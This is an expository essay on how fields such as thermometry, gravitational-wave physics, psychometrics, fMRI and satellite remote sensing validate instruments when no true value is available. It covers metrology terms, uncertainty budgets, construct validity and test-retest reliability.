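# How scientific fields validate instruments that have no independent ground truth

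## The problem of checking an instrument when the true value cannot be seen

Validating a measuring instrument means finding out whether its readings support the claims people make from them. The main step, comparing a reading with a known value, is usually easy. If a kitchen scale shows 1,020 grams with a one-kilogram weight on it, it reads 20 grams too high at that load. The check works because someone had already established the mass of the weight without using that scale.

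Many instruments cannot be checked the way a scale is checked with a known weight. Neuroscientists reconstruct the wiring of living brains from scans. Psychologists score intelligence and anxiety from tests and questionnaires. Satellites return a single moisture figure for a patch of ground forty kilometres across, and AI researchers build tools meant to show what a model represents inside. The people who use these instruments can rarely compare a reading with the true value, so they have found other tests, each of which does part of what a known weight does for a scale.

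### What the known weight supplies

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), contains most of the settled terms that metrology, the science of measurement, uses for this problem. A *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure, specified closely enough to settle what would count as a right answer. "Anna's height" is too vague, because people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than at night; "Anna's height on getting up, without shoes" is more precise. A *true value* is any value consistent with that specification. In the vocabulary, true values are considered unknowable in practice, partly because instruments are imperfect and partly because specifications always leave something out. For example, a table has a slightly different length along each edge if measured finely enough, so "the length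 of the table" refers to a small range of values.

*Random error* changes unpredictably from one reading to the next, like the varying delay of a thumb on a stopwatch. *Systematic error* stays constant or changes in a predictable way. For example, a tape measure missing its first centimetre adds one centimetre to every reading. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree, which anyone can test on a bathroom scale by stepping on and off it. The broken tape would be very reliable because its error is the same each time.

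*Calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to values that a reference supplies. A cook who puts a thermometer in ice water and finds that it shows 2 °C has calibrated it at one point. *Traceability* is an unbroken chain of such calibrations. An inspector checks the grocer's scale with a test weight, a laboratory has checked the test weight against a better one, and so on up to a national standard, with the uncertainty stated at each link. *Validation* is wider than any of this. A step counter may count steps perfectly and still be poor evidence of its wearer's fitness. (Psychologists have rival theories of what validity consists in.)

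A little algebra shows what goes missing without a reference. Write each reading as

x = T + b + e

where T is the true value, b the systematic error and e the random error. Averaging a hundred independent readings shrinks the random part about tenfold and leaves b untouched, so the average settles near T + b. Anyone who knows T can subtract it and read off b. Anyone who does not know T is stuck with the sum. A perfect scale under a 1,000-gram loaf and a scale that reads 20 grams heavy under a 980-gram loaf show the same number, however many times the baker weighs the bread.

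Combining many imperfect instruments may not reveal the true value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that the instruments might share a bias, in which case their errors do not cancel. Metrologists have partly adapted their definitions to the problem of unknown true values. OIML defines error as the measured value minus a *reference* value, and counts the error as known only where a suitable reference exists. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote in April 2026, also defines accuracy through reference values and makes true values a special case. These definitions are sensible, but they do not provide a reference where none exists.

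### The thermometer circle

Temperature is a good case study because physicists once had serious difficulty checking thermometers and no longer do. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed this history in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's lecture notes on the book reproduce its main arguments and data.

Suppose a maker fills three glass tubes, one with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. The maker marks each tube at the melting point of ice (0) and the boiling point of water (100), then divides the space between the marks evenly. All three agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol stands at 44 and the water at 26. At most one of these fluids can be expanding evenly with temperature, and the readings alone don't show which one, if any.

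Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Someone wants to know a quantity X, here temperature, that they cannot observe directly, so they observe Y, the volume of a fluid, and infer X through a law, X = f(Y). To test the law, they would need to know both X and Y on a range of occasions, but X is the quantity they are trying to measure.

Jean-André De Luc thought he could test thermometers against a temperature found without one. He mixed known amounts of ice-cold and boiling water and calculated the temperature of the mixture. In results published in 1772, on a scale that put boiling at 80, he compared thermometers filled with different fluids at a calculated 40 degrees. Mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree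 it rises, and checking that assumption requires a thermometer. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that the mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, while John Dalton argued in 1808 that they were hotter.

Both critics reasoned from theories in which heat was a fluid called caloric. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to settle the question outright with caloric theory, but he did no better. He took the pressure of a gas to be P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature to be T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas and c is the free caloric in each molecule. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is a true measure of temperature. The algebra is correct, but nobody could measure c, and physicists later abandoned caloric.

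One could also settle the question by defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows. Some philosophers have held that all measurement standards rest on such conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view makes the choice of standard look arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists choose standards based on evidence and replace them when they find better ones.

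Victor Regnault, working in Paris in the 1840s, set a weaker requirement for thermometers than accuracy. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same situation. Regnault called this comparability, and one can test it without knowing any true temperatures.

Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because they disagreed with one another. At a point where an air thermometer read 250 °C, mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass read 253.00, 250.05, 251.85 and 251.44. At 350 °C, two of them differed by 6.5 degrees. The glass expands along with the mercury, and each kind expands differently. Regnault then built air thermometers that held air at different densities, with pressures of about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. Up to 340 °C, they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. The choice of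 gas mattered more. Near 320 °C, a thermometer filled with a sulphur compound read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer.

Regnault's test assumed very little. It required that a place have only one temperature at a given time, which Chang calls the principle of single value, and it used no theory of heat. One awkward fact was that the apparatus itself contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and because the discrepancies between mercury and air thermometers were small at such low temperatures. In any case, the test concerned whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had arrived at them.

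The test is excellent for rejecting instruments but weak for certifying them. NYU's notes on a later chapter point out that Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and the comparisons stopped at about 340 °C. If air expands unevenly in the same way in every air thermometer, the thermometers will all agree and all be wrong. Similarly, if a factory cut the first centimetre off every tape measure, the tapes would agree with one another but give wrong lengths. The test also doesn't guarantee that exactly one type of instrument will pass. Two types could each have agreed internally but disagreed with each other, or every type could have failed. Somebody also has to decide that 0.29 degrees is close enough. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, following Chang, describes this as a trained judgement about when convergence is good enough to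 support further work.

### Rough standards that build better ones

Chang attributes thermometry's progress despite this problem to *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start with the standard they have, even though they know it is rough. They use it to build a better one, which they then use to correct the first.

People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermoscopes, devices that show warmer and colder without numbers, because these mostly agreed with touch. They then trusted the thermoscope over touch when the two disagreed, as when tap water feels hot to a hand that has spent a minute in the snow. Numbered thermometers later refined the thermoscope. Regnault's air thermometer was also a product of iteration, since mercury thermometers were used to build it and it then revealed their faults. Gas thermometers have also been used to calibrate mercury ones. The Stanford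 Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, which looks circular because the thermometer itself relies on thermal expansion. The experimenter can avoid the circularity by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on thermal expansion.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that the circle looks vicious only to someone who insists on a starting point free of assumptions. That seems right. But while iteration visibly increases coherence, a set of instruments and theories can be coherent and still be wrong. Chang's own history illustrates this risk. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics rejected his scale. According to NYU, Chang thinks each standard the critics preferred was as poorly founded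 as Wedgwood's, and that the main thing in their favour was that they agreed with each other. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are less alike. The rivals to clay included timing how long a hot body took to cool and measuring the expansion of air, and there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong in the same way.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Thermometer makers knew that hot and cold existed, but in the late 1960s nobody had observed gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. The American physicist Joseph Weber then claimed to have detected them using large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set ringing. His evidence was that two widely separated bars rang together more often than chance allowed. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* reports that the rate of events was about a thousand times what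 people expected from Einstein's theory, and that six other experiments found nothing.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, called the general problem behind their dispute the *experimenter's regress*. A good detector is one that finds the waves if they exist, but finding out whether they exist requires a good detector. As Collins (2018) restates the argument in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, experiments depend on skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. If people disagree about what the right result is, they can argue indefinitely over whose experiment was competent. Collins thinks that pressure within the community ended the argument. Several groups had found nothing but allowed that this might be because they lacked skill. *Son of Seven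 Sexes* (Collins, 1981) credits the physicist Richard Garwin with publishing the first unqualified rejection, after which others wrote in the same way.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had won on the evidence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists the reasons:

- The critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them. Weber's analysis procedure missed such pulses, whether Weber or the critics ran it.
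- They exchanged data and programs with one another and confirmed each other's results.
- They ran Weber's preferred procedure on their own data and still saw no waves.
- Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences, and had once reported coincidences between detectors whose data came from times four hours apart.

The last item is hard to dismiss, because a method that finds its signal where none can exist is producing false positives.

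Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that calibration does not end the regress, because an electrical pulse applied to a bar is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and one can always dispute whether it is a good one. Weber made a similar argument, that real waves came in longer pulses than his critics assumed and that their analysis was worse at detecting them. The critics then looked for long pulses. Weber had also suggested that the bars might release stored energy and amplify weak waves. Ronald Drever's group tested this by spending two months injecting pulses too small to see, and none of them became visible.

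Specific experiments thus answered specific excuses, and by about 1975 most physicists had reasonably stopped taking the excuses seriously. Collins does not deny that this was reasonable, and he objects to being read as accusing the physicists of irrationality. On the Weber case itself, then, Franklin has the stronger argument. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (Almassi, 2009) takes a position between the two and treats the dispute as both social and evidential.

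Collins's logical point still holds. Calibration with a stand-in replaces the question of whether the detector works with the question of whether the stand-in is enough like the real thing. The new question is narrower and experiments can often address it, but it still needs an answer. Franklin concedes in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the Weber case is atypical, and that in most of physics the test signal is clearly adequate. That is true for a physicist who tests a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum is well known, but researchers who score anxiety or map a living brain usually face the same doubt about their stand-ins as in the Weber case.

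The regress also arises only when there is no agreed sign that an experiment has worked. Collins studied a laboratory that struggled to copy a new kind of laser, but its scientists could tell whether they had succeeded because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Gravitational-wave researchers had no such sign until September 2015, when far larger instruments made a detection that physicists accepted. Collins observes that physicists could then judge the competence of a gravitational-wave experiment by what it found. Gravitational waves, whose detection had been in question, became a standard for checking detectors, much as the air thermometer had become a standard for checking mercury thermometers.

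### Four reasons why a true value is missing

"No ground truth" covers several different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

Sometimes the true value could have been measured but wasn't. Climate scientists, for example, fit a model of the atmosphere to nearby data to estimate past air temperatures in regions where nobody took readings. It makes sense to test such a method where the answer is known, for instance by hiding some real readings and trying to recover them. It remains uncertain whether the places with thermometers resemble the places without them.

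Sometimes a reference measurement is available only at a different scale from the instrument being checked. For example, a satellite estimates average soil moisture over a footprint forty kilometres wide, while a buried probe measures a few centimetres of soil. Even a very accurate probe may be a poor reference for the satellite, because the ground a hundred metres away may be wetter. Using more probes helps, but the method chosen to combine their readings into one average introduces its own errors.

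Sometimes the measurand is a *construct*, a property that people infer from its effects and never observe directly. For example, examiners testing comprehension of English see a candidate's answers but cannot observe the comprehension itself, and they may disagree about what it includes. A good statistical fit between the answers and a model does not settle what the test measures, so examiners have to check whether scores relate to other things in the ways expected of the construct.

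Sometimes the instrument itself realises the standard, as when caesium clocks put the definition of the second into practice. When two of the best clocks disagree, there is no better clock to check them against, so metrologists can only compare them with one another and model what might be disturbing each. This problem is less serious than it sounds because metrologists have an agreed definition of what the clocks are supposed to do, which is often missing for constructs.

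Each substitute for a true value leaves some kind of error undetected.

| Substitute for the true value | What one checks | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The same instrument again | Whether readings of an unchanged thing agree | Any constant error |
| Other instruments of the same type | Whether the type is comparable, in Regnault's sense | An error that the whole type shares |
| A blank, where the thing sought is absent | Whether the instrument reads nothing | Errors that arise only when something is there |
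| An object with known contents, or a planted signal | Whether the instrument recovers what someone put in | Differences between the test case and the real one |
| An instrument that works on another principle | Whether the two agree | An error with a common cause |
| Other laboratories or analysts | Whether they reach the same result | Faults in a method they all use |
| A prediction from theory | Whether readings vary as the theory requires | A mistake in the theory |
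| A reference value fixed by agreement | How far readings depart from it | A poor choice of reference |

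## Stating what the instrument is meant to measure

Before testing an instrument, someone has to write down the measurand (the quantity being measured), the claim people will base on the reading, and every assumption that connects the two. When a grocer weighs apples in a paper bag, the measurand is the mass on the pan, and the claim is that the customer owes for that mass of apples. The connecting assumption is that the bag weighs almost nothing. If the bag is heavy, the customer overpays even when the scale is accurate, and no test of the scale would reveal the error.

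### From blood oxygen to an active brain region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires many more assumptions than weighing apples. Suppose a volunteer in a scanner alternates between reading words and looking at strings of made-up letters. The signal from one small block of brain tissue is one per cent higher while the volunteer reads words, and the researchers report that this region is active in reading.

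An fMRI scanner detects an effect of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rather than neurons firing. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic, which disturbs the scanner's field and makes the signal fade sooner. When neurons are more active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use. The amount of oxygen-poor haemoglobin therefore falls and the signal rises, peaking about five seconds later.

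Strictly, the measurement is a difference in a magnetic signal between two conditions. Inferring from that difference that "this region is active in reading" takes at least six steps.

| Step | What has to be true | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| From signal to blood oxygen | The signal rose because of blood oxygen, not because the volunteer moved or breathed differently | The physics is well tested; movement and breathing need checking in every scan |
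| From one result to a real difference | Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large | Testable on scans in which nobody performs a task |
| From the place of the blood change to the place of the neurons | The blood changed beside the neurons responsible | Partly tested; veins can carry the change several millimetres away |
| From blood to neurons | A change in neural activity caused the change in blood | Tested with electrodes, mostly in animals and in some regions |
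| From neural change to "active" | The change is of the kind that the word suggests | A matter of definition; the signal does not separate excitation from inhibition |
| From activity to reading | The two conditions differ only in reading | Seldom tested; it depends on the design of each experiment |

Researchers have tested the inference from blood signals to neural activity by measuring both at once. In 2001 Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys during fMRI scanning. The fMRI signal rose with electrical activity, but it tracked the firing of neurons slightly less well than it tracked the slow voltage changes that mostly reflect a region's input and internal processing. A region may therefore show a strong signal because it receives a lot of input, even if it sends little output. But in 2009 Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das,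 who tracked blood optically in awake monkeys, found that when the animals expected a trial to begin, the blood supply to their visual cortex rose in a way that the neural activity recorded there did not predict.

The step from activity to reading is weak for a different reason. Unlike made-up strings, words have meaning, but they may also be more interesting, so the volunteer may pay more attention to them. A better comparison condition might help, but a better scanner would not. Some claims add a seventh step. Concluding that a volunteer is afraid because the amygdala is active assumes that little besides fear activates it, which is false.

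### The uncertainty budget

Metrologists have a more exact way to state what an instrument is meant to measure, which works best when they can put a number on each assumption. They start by defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. According to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's main guide to stating uncertainty, how much detail the definition needs depends on the accuracy required. For example, if someone needs the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre, the definition must include the temperature, because warming the bar by one degree Celsius lengthens it by about 12 micrometres. They can leave the temperature out if the nearest millimetre is enough.

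The right measurand also depends on what the result is for. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020) gives the example of the diameter of a machined part that is not perfectly round. For a piston, which has to fit inside a cylinder, the relevant diameter is that of the smallest circle that encloses its outline. For the cylinder, it is that of the largest circle that fits inside. Both are called "the diameter", so an engineer could measure the wrong one accurately and build an engine that jams.

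JCGM uses the term *definitional uncertainty* for the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition of the measurand, and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. For example, Anna's height varies during the day, so if its definition doesn't specify a time, a finer ruler will not remove the resulting uncertainty.

An *uncertainty budget* lists everything that could make the result wrong, with a size for each item. JCGM names ten common sources, including an incomplete definition, an unrepresentative sample, poorly known environmental conditions and inexact reference standards. Metrologists first correct for the systematic errors they know about, then express the doubt that remains in each item as a standard deviation. They may calculate it from repeated readings or take it from other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate. They also convert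 every item into its effect on the final result. If the components are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

Suppose a potter wants the average temperature inside a kiln. The thermometer's display contributes 0.3 °C of uncertainty, its calibration 0.4 °C, and temperature differences within the kiln 1.2 °C. If these errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3 °C. This is less than their plain sum because independent errors partly cancel. If the three errors always rose and fell together, the total would be 1.9 °C.

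Squaring makes the largest component dominate. If the potter bought a flawless thermometer and removed both smaller components, the uncertainty would fall only from 1.3 to 1.2 °C. The largest component does not depend on the quality of the thermometer. Halving it, perhaps by measuring in several places, would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.8 °C, so it is the only component worth reducing.

Now suppose the potter never thought of the differences within the kiln. The budget would contain only 0.3 and 0.4, and the stated uncertainty would be 0.5 °C instead of 1.3 °C. The arithmetic would look right, and the result would seem better than that of a more careful potter who had listed all three components. OIML warns that leaving out a component can make the uncertainty unrealistically small and even make the value itself wrong.

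This can happen in the most careful laboratories. A one-kilogram mass standard made of stainless steel is larger than one made of platinum-iridium because steel is less dense, so its centre of gravity sits little more than a centimetre higher. Gravity weakens slightly with height. According to OIML, ignoring this when comparing the two standards produces an error of about 3 micrograms, roughly as large as the uncertainty that the laboratory would state for the whole measurement.

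More scatter in the readings than the budget predicts suggests that the budget is missing a component. But a missing systematic error, like the one from gravity, adds no scatter. Finding it requires deliberately varying the conditions or measuring the same thing in another way.

Metrologists still disagree about what uncertainty is, though the dispute makes little difference to the potter's arithmetic. A recent proposal defined it as the doubt about a measurand's true value that remains after measuring. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that this turns a mathematical quantity into a state of mind and assumes that each measurand has a single true value, when most are defined too loosely to have one. JCGM's two working groups could not agree, so the draft of the new vocabulary keeps the old definition, which concerns the spread of values that one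 could reasonably attribute to the measurand (*28th Meeting*, 2026).

### When the measurand is a construct

For a construct such as anxiety, incomplete definition may be the largest source of measurement uncertainty, and nobody knows how large it is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate a psychological test when no outside criterion is good enough to check it against. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other things, which they called a *nomological network*. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious students sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, that their friends rate them as tense, and that their anxiety has little to do with social class. Investigators then check whether the test scores follow these predictions. A correlation with sweating alone is weak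 evidence, because the test might be measuring ambition, and ambitious students might sweat too. If the scores are unrelated to career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

This approach lets a measure become better than the standard first used to judge it, as thermometers became better than the sense of touch. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

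The main objection is that psychologists rarely have such a network. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, calls what they have instead "nomological sketchwork". If the theory is vague, nobody can tell whether a prediction failed because of the test, the theory or the other measure. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow their 1955 advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

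Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The best argument for requiring a cause is that correlations are too easy to find. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. Borsboom observes that if measurement were only correlation, everything would measure everything else to some extent.

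It is hard to establish whether the attribute exists. Borsboom admits that a statistical model with a single hidden cause can fit the scores well even if that cause is not real, though fitting the model at least tests the idea. His definition also allows some very poor tests. If a mathematics exam mostly reflects reading skill but mathematical ability slightly affects the marks, the exam is valid for mathematical ability. Borsboom accepts this because he treats how well a test measures as a separate question. His position is consistent, but an examiner usually needs to know both whether a test measures an ability and how well it does so.

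Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two leading theorists of educational testing, hold that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of the scores and not to the test itself, so the same scores can support one use but not another. A mathematics exam written in English may be good evidence of whether newly arrived students can follow a mathematics lesson in English, but poor evidence of their mathematical ability. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it ruled against a company that used general intelligence tests to decide who could have better jobs. The tests excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that the scores were related to performance in those jobs.

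Borsboom replies that this view makes validity cover so many issues that the original question gets lost. Messick allowed that validity could apply even to attributes that are not real. Borsboom doubts that anyone can sensibly ask whether a test measures intelligence if nothing in reality corresponds to it.

Zhao argues in *Measuring the non-existent* that scientists regularly measure constructs whose reality they doubt, and judge the measures without settling whether the constructs exist. A company may find that its customer satisfaction survey predicts who will buy again without knowing whether satisfaction is a single thing inside customers' heads. Zhao would therefore reverse the usual order by having researchers first establish that a test serves its purpose, then build theories about why it does. They would claim that the construct exists only if making that claim proved scientifically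 useful.

This describes much of what testers do, but a test used only because it works may stop working without warning. Zhao discusses an example from the education researcher Lorrie Shepard, in which scores on the American medical school entrance exam predict who will do well, and applicants respond by taking science courses instead of humanities to raise their scores. The exam may then stop picking out the best future students. Someone with a theory of why the scores had predicted success might have anticipated this. Cronbach and Meehl had made the related point that counsellors need some idea of what a test measures, because they often have to predict how someone will behave in situations where nobody has tried the test.

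Much of the disagreement goes away once people write down what they are claiming. If they claim only that customers with high scores will buy again, evidence that those customers do is enough, as long as conditions stay the same. A claim that a test detects something inside a person needs evidence that the thing exists and affects the scores, which accurate predictions alone don't fully provide.

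### Shared names and renamed proxies

Two people can use the same word for different measurands without noticing. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others and another who includes repressed hostility. If quiet but resentful people get high scores on a questionnaire, the second researcher will conclude that the test works and the first that it doesn't. More data will not settle their disagreement, because it is about the definition.

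Researchers also often measure something convenient and give it the name of the construct. Hours since the last meal are easy to record, so a researcher may call them "hunger". But if hunger means the body's need for food, a rat that has run all night is hungrier than one that has slept, even if both last ate at the same time, and recording that time more accurately would not reveal the difference.

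The mistake is harder to spot when the proxy sounds reasonable. In the 1950s, psychologists measured "empathy" by asking judges to watch a stranger briefly and predict the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on how the judges saw people in general, and so were not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. A judge who assumed that everyone gives average answers could do quite well without looking at the stranger.

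A simple way to check a claim is to replace the name of what was measured with the procedure used to measure it, and see whether the claim still sounds right. "Hungry rats learn faster" becomes "rats that ate longer ago learn faster". "This region is active in reading" becomes "the magnetic signal here was one per cent higher during words than during made-up strings". The check is also useful for a detector of deception in AI models, where "deception" might mean a false statement or an intention to mislead.

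## Repeating measurements and measuring blanks

The two easiest ways to test an instrument are to measure the same thing again and to measure something that lacks what the instrument is meant to detect. Neither requires knowing the true value. A baker can learn a fair amount about a scale by weighing one loaf five times and then weighing an empty pan.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Psychologists judge how well measurements repeat by comparing the errors with the real differences between people. In classical test theory, a person's score is a *true score* plus an error that changes from one occasion to the next. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not error:

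reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The name "true score" is misleading. It means the average a person would get over endless repetitions, so it includes any constant error.

Researchers cannot observe true scores directly, so they estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice, which is the test-retest method. They usually summarise the result as an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). Suppose two groups of four children squeeze a grip meter, which reads in kilograms, on Monday and again on Tuesday. The children in the first group vary in age, while those in the second are all the same age.

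| | Mixed ages, Monday | Mixed ages, Tuesday | One age, Monday | One age, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Second child | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Third child | 16 | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Fourth child | 20 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

Every child's two readings differ by 2 kg, so the meter is equally noisy in both groups. For two sessions, the version of the ICC used by Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, is

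ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B reflects the spread between people and E the error. In the mixed group, the children's averages are 11, 13, 17 and 19, and the group's average is 15. The squared distances from 15 add up to 40. Multiplying by the two sessions and dividing by three (one less than the number of children) gives B = 26.7. Each of the eight readings is 1 kg away from that child's own average, so the squared errors add up to 8, and dividing by three again gives E = 2.7. The ICC is 24/29.3, or 0.82.

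In the second group the averages are 14, 14, 16 and 16. B is 2.7, the same as E, so the ICC is zero. The averages differ by no more than errors of this size would produce.

So the same meter has a reliability of 0.82 with one group and zero with the other. It is still useful in the second group because it shows that children of that age can squeeze with about 15 kg of force, though it can't show which of them is strongest.

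### Brain scans that work for groups and fail for individuals

Elliott and colleagues found this pattern in functional MRI. They collected 56 articles in which researchers had scanned people twice during the same task and calculated ICCs for the activity in particular brain regions. An ICC below 0.40 is usually labelled poor and one above 0.75 excellent. In the 77 experiments for which researchers reported every coefficient, the average was 0.397. In 13 others, they reported only coefficients that passed some cut-off, which raised the average to 0.705.

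The older studies used a mixture of scanners and methods, so the team also analysed two newer sets of scans. In one, 45 people repeated seven tasks about 140 days apart, and in the other, 20 people repeated four tasks about 79 days apart. For the region that each task was supposed to activate, the ICCs ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. These regions were not detectably more reliable than regions chosen for other tasks.

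Psychologists designed the tasks to make everybody respond in the same way, which leaves little difference between people to measure, as with the children of one age. This explains the result better than poor scanning does, because each task activated its target region strongly in the group average, and the average thickness of the same people's cortex had an ICC above 0.93.

Subtracting one condition's signal from the other's lowers reliability further. Suppose that in each condition the true scores have a variance of 8 and the errors a variance of 2, so each has a reliability of 0.8. If people's true scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.9, most of the variation between people cancels, and the variance of the true differences is only 8 + 8 − 2 × 0.9 × 8 = 1.6. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 4. The reliability of the difference is therefore 1.6/(1.6 + 4),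 or 0.29.

Low reliability also hides real relationships. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe between two measures is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.397 and behaviour is measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.3 will be observed as about 0.19. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a study would need more than 214 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but the median sample size in fMRI studies was 28.5.

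Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* that small samples and dated measures had made fMRI look less reliable than it is. They cited eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images, in which models that combined signals from many parts of the brain had ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals. They also noted that some medical uses don't require reliable differences between people. A later study of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, also found high reliability. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* attributes the disagreement mainly to averaging each person's trials into one score before calculating the ICC, which gives poor estimates when single trials are noisy. A hierarchical model avoids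 this by estimating the noise between trials separately.

These replies refute the idea that fMRI is unreliable in general, which Elliott's team had not claimed. They give less reason to trust the simple regional scores that the team tested. A hierarchical model may show that a person's underlying response is stable, but a clinic that scans a patient once for ten minutes still has a noisy score. More data per person may help. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, the researchers first scanned two volunteers at length and found that, for most tasks, maps made from separate half-hours of data agreed well. This shows that one person's map is repeatable, but not that the scans can reliably rank people.

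### Why a reliable instrument can still be wrong

A constant error does not affect reliability, as with the tape measure that had lost its first centimetre. This version of the ICC ignores any shift that affects everyone equally, so it would not change even if the grip meter added 3 kg only on Tuesday. Elliott's team chose it for that reason, since people may get used to a task by the second scan.

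Some systematic errors raise reliability. Suppose the meter's handle is too wide for small hands, so it always reads too low for the same children. The readings then vary more between children but not between days, which raises the ICC. Similarly, two volunteers whose neurons respond identically may give different fMRI readings every time because their blood vessels differ. Low reliability is therefore a good reason to reject an instrument meant for comparing people, but high reliability shows only that the instrument measures something stable.

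### Telling a changing sensor from a changing Earth

Test-retest comparisons also assume that the thing measured stays the same. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* points out that this is false for moods and for slow changes such as ageing. Researchers measuring a mood can split one session's data in half and compare the halves, but that doesn't help with an instrument that has to work for decades.

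Satellite operators often face this problem. If a satellite's readings of sunlight reflected from a forest fall by 2 per cent in five years, either the forest has darkened or the sensor has lost sensitivity. More readings of the forest will not show which, so operators also measure targets that they expect to stay the same.

Some satellites carry their own devices for checking the sensor, such as a lamp or a panel that scatters sunlight into it. These are convenient, but they degrade in space too, and their light usually takes a different path through the optics than light from the Earth. *New Approach for Temporal Stability Evaluation of Pseudo-Invariant Calibration Sites (PICS)* (2019) notes that the detectors on Landsat 7, an American satellite that photographed land surfaces, were more stable than the onboard devices used to check them.

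Deserts are a common alternative because little grows or gets built there. The US Geological Survey's *Calibration Test Site Becomes Agricultural Hotspot* describes a problem at one of the best sites, in southern Egypt. In the late 1990s, Landsat 5's readings of the site began to fall, and the sensor appeared to the agency's engineers to be fading. When they looked at the images, they saw that round irrigated fields had replaced some of the sand.

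They were lucky that the change was so visible. If a desert darkened by 1 per cent a year while the sensor stayed stable, operators might conclude that the sensor was losing sensitivity and raise all its readings to compensate. After ten years, forests and ice sheets that had not changed would appear about 10 per cent brighter.

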